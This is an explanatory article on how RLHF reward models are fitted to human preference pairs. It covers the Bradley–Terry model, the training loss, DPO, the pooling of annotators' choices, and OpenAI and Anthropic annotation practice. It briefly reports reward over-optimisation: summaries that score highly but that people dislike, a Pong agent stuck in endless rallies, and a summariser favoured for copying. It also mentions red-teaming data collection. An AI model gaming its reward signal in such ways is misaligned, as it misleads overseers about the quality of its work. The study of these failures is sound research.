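# Reward models trained on human preferences, and how pooled preferences differ from individual ones

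## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to choose. Hardly anyone can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of AI assistants collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model, the network that writes the answers, until its answers get high scores.

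RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of a longer process called post-training. Developers also train the model to imitate written examples and to solve tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training covers what those methods handle badly, mostly style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

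The annotators who choose between answers are crowdworkers, contractors or sometimes a product's users, and their preferences differ. The usual procedure nevertheless treats all their choices as if one person had made them, so the score reflects the preferences of the group, not of any particular member.

### What one row of data contains

The data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer an annotator chose. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is a numbered list, and answer B gives the same advice in a paragraph and adds a warning about hot water. If the annotator chooses B, the row contains the question, both answers and that choice. It doesn't record why the annotator chose B, and the version used for training usually leaves out who the annotator was.

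In a dialogue, the prompt is the whole conversation up to that point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons from dialogues. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two possible answers, picked one, and continued the conversation, so a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. Crowdworkers could also indicate how strongly they preferred their pick. The team discarded comparisons marked with the weakest available preference and counted the rest as binary choices of equal weight, whether the preference was slight or strong.

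Other designs record slightly more than which answer a person prefers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, and could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the incomparable pairs.

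Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Scoring also requires annotators to share a scale and apply it consistently over hundreds of items, while a comparison requires them to consider only the two items in front of them. The statistician Ralph Bradley made a similar case from food research in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). He recommended the method for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available", and added that tasters judge better when they have few samples to consider at once and their senses don't tire. According to Lambert, language-model developers commonly train on relative choices and often use ratings as metadata.

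But each comparison provides at most one bit of information. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. Turning many comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly everyone makes the same assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley and Milton Terry published it in *Biometrika* in 1952, in a paper that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists as "The rank analysis of incomplete block designs". The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the Elo ratings used in modern chess are closely related.

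Give every item $i$ a positive number $\pi_i$, its worth. The probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is then $i$'s share of their combined worth:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three times out of four. For training it is handier to work with the logarithm of the worth, $r_i = \log \pi_i$, which can be any number, positive or negative. Put $e^{r_i}$ for $\pi_i$, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, and the formula becomes

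$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The further apart the scores, the closer the prediction comes to certainty.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen ways to derive this curve. The one that shows most plainly what the model assumes goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who required that odds multiply along a chain. If judges pick A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, then they must pick A over C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The rule then holds for every chain of items only if each item has a number and the log-odds of a choice are the difference between the two items' numbers.

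The exact shape of the curve matters less than the assumption that each item has a single score. An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone uses the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry use the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions that come with a single score: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, only score differences count, and choices are independent across pairs, with no effects of the particular annotator. The guide also notes that real data often violate these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation that is useful because it yields a simple loss.

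Food researchers could test the approximation. Bradley analyzes 372 judgments among four versions of a product, with more than fifty for every pair the tasters compared, and finds no reason to doubt the fit. This check is harder with written answers because hardly any pair comes up twice. For the same reason, nobody can estimate each answer's worth from a table of wins. Instead, a function has to compute the score from the text, including text that no annotator has seen.

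### From choices to a training loss

Call that function $r_\theta(x, y)$: the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the network. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the network gives the recorded choice the probability

$$\sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Training looks for the parameters that make the whole record of choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of its rows. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns "make this large" into "make this small". What remains, for each preference pair, is the loss

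$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise choices. With natural logarithms, it comes to this:

| Score difference | Predicted chance that the annotator picks the higher-scored answer | Loss if so | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
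| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If the reward model scores one answer 1.0 higher than the other, it predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will choose the higher-scored answer. The training loss is 0.31 if the annotator does and 1.31 if the annotator chooses the other one. A larger score difference would raise the loss for a wrong prediction by much more than it would lower the loss for a right one.

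The less likely the model considered a choice, the larger the correction. At a score difference of 1.0, a choice for the higher-scored answer widens the gap with a correction of strength 0.27, and a choice against it narrows the gap with a correction of strength 0.73. The corrections cancel when 73 choices in 100 go to the higher-scored answer, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. The fitted difference therefore settles at the log-odds of the choices, which is about 1.0 for a 73–27 split and about 2.2 for 90–10. In practice each pair usually has only one judgment, and the network reaches such values by scoring similar pairs similarly.

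A 73–27 split can mean that one person wavered between two answers that are nearly as good as each other, or that 73 people firmly want one answer while 27 just as firmly want the other. The loss and the score difference are the same in both cases.

The bare formula also handles slips of attention poorly. People misclick at some steady rate however obvious the better answer is, but the logistic curve predicts that errors vanish as the gap in reward grows. When the two rewards differ by 10, a single misclick adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and caps the loss from one slip at about 3.

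### Scores without a zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the wine-stain question 5 and 4. Changing these scores to −5 and −6 leaves the predicted choice the same, because the difference is still 1. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt never changes the loss, even if a different number is used for each prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same choices.

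A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "good". An answer that scores 3 on one prompt also isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another, because no annotator ever compared them. The scores may look sensible across prompts, but the data don't determine how scores on different prompts compare. Developers often shift the scores afterwards so that they average zero over some set of answers, a convention meant to keep later training stable.

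Unlike the zero, the unit of the reward scale has a meaning. Each point of difference between two answers multiplies the odds that the higher-scored one is chosen by $e$, about 2.7. Bai and colleagues convert their scores to chess-style Elo ratings at 174 Elo points per point of reward. They also tested the unit on choices that the network hadn't trained on, by plotting how often the higher-scored answer won against the size of the gap in scores. For a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the plotted points lay very close to the logistic curve, on which the higher-scored answer wins about 73% of the time at a gap of 1.0. This result applies to the crowdworkers who supplied the data and the kind of answers they had been judging.

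### A language model that outputs one number

The function $r_\theta$ has to process text, so developers build it from a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each one, which is a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. Normally, a final layer converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

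Developers make a reward model by replacing that final layer with a scalar head, a much smaller layer with a single output. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Lambert explains that the input is usually the last token's hidden state, because only that state is computed from the entire prompt and answer.

In each training step, the same network separately scores the prompt with the chosen answer and the prompt with the rejected answer. The program subtracts the second score from the first, computes the loss, and adjusts the weights of the head and of the language model beneath it. Most developers go through the data only once, because a network of this size soon starts to memorise individual pairs.

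The reward model scores answers using the knowledge of language that the original model learned from its training text. This is why the approach can work with tens of thousands of comparisons, even though the possible answers are endless.

### Three uses of the choice model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers use such a system during data collection, most often with 16 samples. This method requires generating $n$ answers for every prompt. Developers can instead do the extra generation once, during training, by fine-tuning the language model on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

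Best-of-n only compares answers to one prompt, so it doesn't matter there that the scores have no fixed zero. It can cause problems in a variant of rejection sampling that takes the highest-scoring answers from a whole batch of prompts. Lambert illustrates the variant with five prompts and four answers each, where the top five answers include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would change no predicted choice, but it would move all four of that prompt's answers into the top five.

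Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Left to run freely, this would drive the language model towards strange texts that happen to score well, far from anything the annotators had judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

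$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ ($\pi$ no longer refers to Bradley and Terry's worths), and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the tuned model writes. The number $\beta$ controls how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become 148 times more likely than at the start has a log-ratio of 5 and a penalty of 0.5, so its reward must be 0.5 higher to compensate. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty.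 It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers, which could otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring one.

The best possible solution to this trade-off has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Take two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, with a score difference of 1.0. If $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model gives them in the ratio 73 to 27, exactly as the annotators chose. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the direction is clear: unless the penalty is heavy, an answer that won 73% of the choices becomes the answer nearly everyone gets.

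Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It reads the exact solution backwards. If every reward function has a best model, then every model is the best one for some reward function, and solving for it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model only uses differences between answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Call the term that remains, computed for the model in training, $s_\theta(x, y)$. Put it into the usual loss in place of the reward model's score, and one can train the language model on preference pairs directly:

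$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

In DPO, an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since the start of training, and the loss falls when the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and according to Lambert, many well-known models have used it or a variant, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the probability of the chosen answer can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls faster. Another is that the model learns from answers collected beforehand, often from other models, instead of from what it would write itself. DPO makes the same assumptions about annotators as a reward model does: each answer has one score, and a logistic curve relates score differences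 to choices.

### Pooled, group-level and individual preferences

Bradley and Terry's paper already contained a small case in which the choice of whose judgments to combine decides the result. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Bradley gives the counts:

| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's choices | 1 | 7 | 7 |
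| Judge 2's choices | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Both together | 8 | 12 | 10 |

In the combined counts, chance would produce differences this large more than half the time (chi-square 1.07, with 2 degrees of freedom). A test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.5, which would occur by chance about one time in seventy. Thirty tastings is a small sample, but the results suggest that both judges had preferences among the diets and that combining their choices hid them.

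Pooled preferences are choices by many annotators, treated as if one person had made them. Some researchers call these the generic signal. A reward model fitted to them has the form $r(x, y)$, whose only inputs are a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

Individual preferences are choices linked to the person who made them, so one can fit a reward $r_u(x, y)$ for each person $u$. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the same Bradley–Terry formula and loss to each user's choices separately to get one reward model per user. The difficulty is that a single person supplies few choices.

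Group-level preferences lie between individual and pooled ones. Choices by people who share an attribute, such as a country or an age bracket, are pooled to give a reward $r_g(x, y)$ for group $g$. Bradley's report includes a test for whether groups of respondents differ in the worths they assign. The test on the two pork judges is an instance of it, with one person in each group.

The standard loss $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$ contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no variable for the person who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation, annotators choose according to a utility $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the answer and $z$ might be the annotator's identity, income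 or mood, or the criterion the instructions gave. The reward model can only learn a function of $a$, so training has to merge the different values of $z$, whether or not anyone has decided how.

The Bradley–Terry model does not require pooling different judges' preferences. Statisticians have published versions with terms for the individual judge, and Hamilton and colleagues cite several of them. To use one for a language model, developers would need datasets that record who made each choice and a reward model that takes the person as an input along with the prompt and the answer.

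## OpenAI's summarisation and instruction-following models

OpenAI developed the usual RLHF procedure in a series of papers between 2017 and 2022. The tasks went from controlling simulated robots to writing summaries, and then to almost anything a customer might type. Most of the early tasks had a built-in score for deciding which of two clips was better. Summaries and open-ended requests have no such score, so the researchers trained annotators to make the choices the researchers would make.

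### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained software agents to control simulated robots and play video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. While the agent practised, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was trained on their latest choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

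Most of the experiments used tasks with a known score, which the team hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the score itself. Results on Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Because the score determined which clip was better, a person's choice could be wrong, and the team could simulate an annotator who always picked the higher-scoring clip. On most Atari games, real people's choices were about as useful as the simulated ones or slightly less so. The team lists human error and inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons for the shortfall.

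The same experiments also revealed a failure that careless annotators didn't cause. When the team collected all the simulated comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from clips of early play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging the agent's current behaviour while it learns.

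### Annotators who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four candidate answers at a time and picked the best, which saved them from reading a new prompt for every pair. The reward model's predicted probability that they pick answer $i$ is

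$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}.$$

With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Teaching style took only 5,000 choices, after which annotators preferred the tuned model's "positive and happy" story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 choices. The resulting model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but using the first three sentences of the text as the summary beat the model in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news comparisons.

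Ziegler and colleagues instructed annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. They thought accuracy alone could not explain why annotators preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, and annotators who mainly did that could get through more work. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged quality by a different standard from the one the model was meant to learn.

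Two of the OpenAI researchers picked the same answer out of four about 60% of the time on Reddit summaries and story continuations, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a Scale annotator agreed 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on continuations. The team had also been collecting choices continuously during training, so the reward model could train on a poor annotator's choices before anyone noticed the problem. They planned to switch to large batches to allow time for checking.

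### Training annotators to agree with researchers

In their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the Reddit task but changed how they worked with annotators. Their goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they said they hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

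The material came from about three million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. The team kept only posts whose original summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would affect the judgments less. Annotators made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, some written by people and others generated by various versions of the model.

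New annotators began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. In the main task, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read it would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10 and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes on a video call, and the researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

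The annotators were trained to agree with the researchers. On one set of comparisons, they did so 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

Annotators preferred summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate those authors, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the tuned models wrote longer summaries. To correct for this, the team fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, and then set the lengths equal. The correction lowered the tuned models' preference rate by about five points, which still left a 6.7-billion-parameter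 model at about 65%.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model. They tuned several language models against an earlier version of theirs, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and had annotators compare the results with the original summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted scores kept rising while annotators liked the summaries less. Measured as KL divergence, the drift was 14 and 18 for the two final models. At a divergence of 250, a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics got a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summary of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge used nearly the same phrases, and both summaries end in a plea for help.

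Annotators had liked the copied summaries of 2019 but did not like these summaries, so the error was in the reward model, which had been trained on a limited number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. The reward model also made milder errors without extreme optimisation. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

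### InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues had cautioned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and suggested hiring annotators from the groups the technology affects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took on such tasks in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 on requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, including requests for stories, advice and sometimes opinions on sensitive subjects.

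The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to seek a broad range of knowledge among the contractors.

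Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 preference pairs and nine give 36. About 33,000 prompts therefore produced roughly ten times as many pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass. Processing all pairs from a prompt in one step prevented the overfitting, and each answer then needed scoring only once.

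InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model it was used to train had 175 billion. Larger reward models took more compute and were sometimes unstable. Annotators preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

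The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test whether the model suited only these 40 people, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors to judge its answers. The second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The gains were therefore not limited to the original annotators, but this is an easy test, because people with quite different tastes can agree that an answer that follows the instruction is better than one that ignores it.

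In a second check, which came closer to measuring individual preferences, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. But a group average could easily hide one annotator whose choices the models regularly got wrong, and all the annotators had passed the same screening.

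The researchers' instructions also shaped the annotators' choices. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers had them reverse this order for the final evaluations. Another instruction may have unintentionally led InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

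Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the InstructGPT team traces the model's behaviour to several groups. The annotators, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, made the choices. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room, and they write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The team doesn't claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. It thinks no single model could suit everyone, and proposes models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. The InstructGPT data would be a poor basis for finding out where such groups differ, because most of the comparisons had only one annotator each.

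### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Suppose they have to decide whether a joke about religion is offensive. If their role is *extension*, they answer as the developers would, and the developers may overrule them when they get it wrong. If it is *evidence*, they help to establish something the developers don't know, such as a fact or what a community thinks. If it is *authority*, they settle the matter because they represent the public, and developers who disagree must still give the decision weight.

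Coyne places all three of OpenAI's language-model projects under extension. Selecting annotators for agreement with researchers and pooling their choices both make sense in that role. If everyone is trying to reproduce the same judgment, a deviating choice is noise, and more choices help average it out. Annotators with authority would need to be representative and independent, and selecting them for agreement with the researchers would undermine both qualities.

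The summarisation data partly support treating disagreement as noise. On comparisons judged by several people, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. Leaving out the annotators with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model. But the researchers' own judgment was not a fixed standard, since they had to discuss a comparison to reach about 95% agreement with each other. Some disagreements also look like differences in priorities. In one example, a woman whose mother had left her was dreading shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of her worries but got one slightly wrong, and the other was accurate but left most of them out. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The instructions ranked accuracy above brevity and style, but also stated that there were no firm rules for trading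 off one quality against another.

Coyne's main criticism is that InstructGPT treated candidates both as a source of evidence, by asking which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, and as an extension of the researchers, by testing them against the researchers' labels. Coyne accepts that developers can delegate a question such as what different groups find offensive. But if the researchers wanted to learn this from the candidates, rejecting those who disagree with them about what is sensitive removes some of the people most likely to tell them something new.

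Coyne also objects that the instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't tell annotators whose idea of these words to apply, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains low agreement in the field. This is a little unfair to InstructGPT, because its instructions for the final evaluations define each word at length and explain how to weigh them against each other. But for borderline cases, the same instructions tell annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. So on the hardest comparisons, people hired to apply the researchers' criteria had to rely on their own preferences, and the reward model could not distinguish these choices from those based on the criteria.

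## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Anthropic chose annotators who wrote well and had interesting conversations with its models, whereas OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide which answer was better. Their choices make up the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset. Anthropic asked them to pick the more helpful of two answers in one half of the dataset and the more harmful one in the other.

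### Helpful, honest, harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant does the task concisely, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach when someone proposes a poor one, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant isn't offensive, declines to help with dangerous acts, and is careful with advice that could have serious consequences.

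The Anthropic team chose the words "helpful" and "harmless" because they are simple and memorable, but acknowledged that they are ambiguous and can conflict, as when someone wants help building a bomb. The team noted that what people consider harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is using the assistant, when and where. Whoever deploys an assistant therefore has to take responsibility for the definition of harm. A reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and an answer can't take these differences into account unless the conversation reveals them.

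Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues looked for cheaper data to train on first. Their method, preference model pretraining, adds a stage between a language model's ordinary training on text and its training on annotators' choices. In this stage, the model learns to score pairs of texts from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, and Wikipedia, where editors quickly revert vandalism. With only 500 or 5,000 comparisons in the final stage, the extra stage made large models clearly more accurate. The benefit carried over to quite different tasks, for example from Stack Exchange answers to summaries.

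Pairs that only separated good texts from bad ones worked better in this stage than finely ranked ones. The team thinks this is because a detailed ranking is hard to unlearn later, while a good-or-bad distinction teaches a model which features matter without giving it strong preferences. With either kind of pair, the reward model learns from the pooled votes and edits of many internet users before it is trained on any annotator's choices.

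### Two tasks with opposite instructions

For the main dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. In the red-teaming task, titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" in the instructions, workers deliberately tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful answer. For training, the less harmful answer counts as the preferred one.

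Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. The researchers wanted red-teamers to be able to exploit a model's weaknesses fully, which was useful for their other work on harmful behaviour.

The researchers write that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, hoping that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. By Coyne's distinction, this seems closer to treating annotators as evidence than to treating them as an extension of the researchers. But the workers did get some guidance. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task discuss sample answers to a question about introducing a new dog to a cat, and warn against one that invents a statistic and another in which the assistant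 claims to have a son who is good with animals. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers on Slack. Most of this guidance was about honesty, and much less was about how to weigh qualities such as brevity and thoroughness against each other.

The team collected the comparisons in three tranches, with better answers each time:

| Tranche | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
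|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The highest-scoring of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The model used to collect the first tranche was trained to respond as if every request followed a prompt containing 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Nearly all the red-teaming data comes from this early model, while almost two thirds of the helpfulness data comes from improved systems.

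The instructions told workers to use the buttons near the middle of the preference scale when two answers were about equally good or bad. The researchers left out the weakest preferences, so the training data contains few pairs of answers that workers judged nearly equal.

### The workers and their agreement

Early on, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. The team read only these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote with sophistication and variety, assuming they would also be better judges. The regular group later grew to around 30. About half came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, and half from the freelancing site Upwork, where the team could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers were all based in the United States, and in a typical week they made 80 to 85% of the regular group's comparisons.

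Of the 28 regular workers who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old, and none were 55 or older. In a larger group of 115 workers, who mainly did red-teaming, 94 were white. A reward model fitted to all these workers' choices reflects the preferences of a small section of the American public, weighted by how much each person worked.

On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The trained annotators of Stiennon and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time. A reward model trained on the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would be expected if some of the disagreement came from slips and personal quirks, because fitting a model to many people's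 choices averages these out. But the evidence is weak because the difference was small. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The team had also tried to check quality by having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers is harder on those topics. Dismissing workers for low agreement would have removed some of the best conversations.

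Annotators also have limits that agreement doesn't measure. In the earlier project, Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. Workers' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers thought the two largest models differed in capability, but that workers with brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly couldn't tell them apart.

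### Accuracy and calibration

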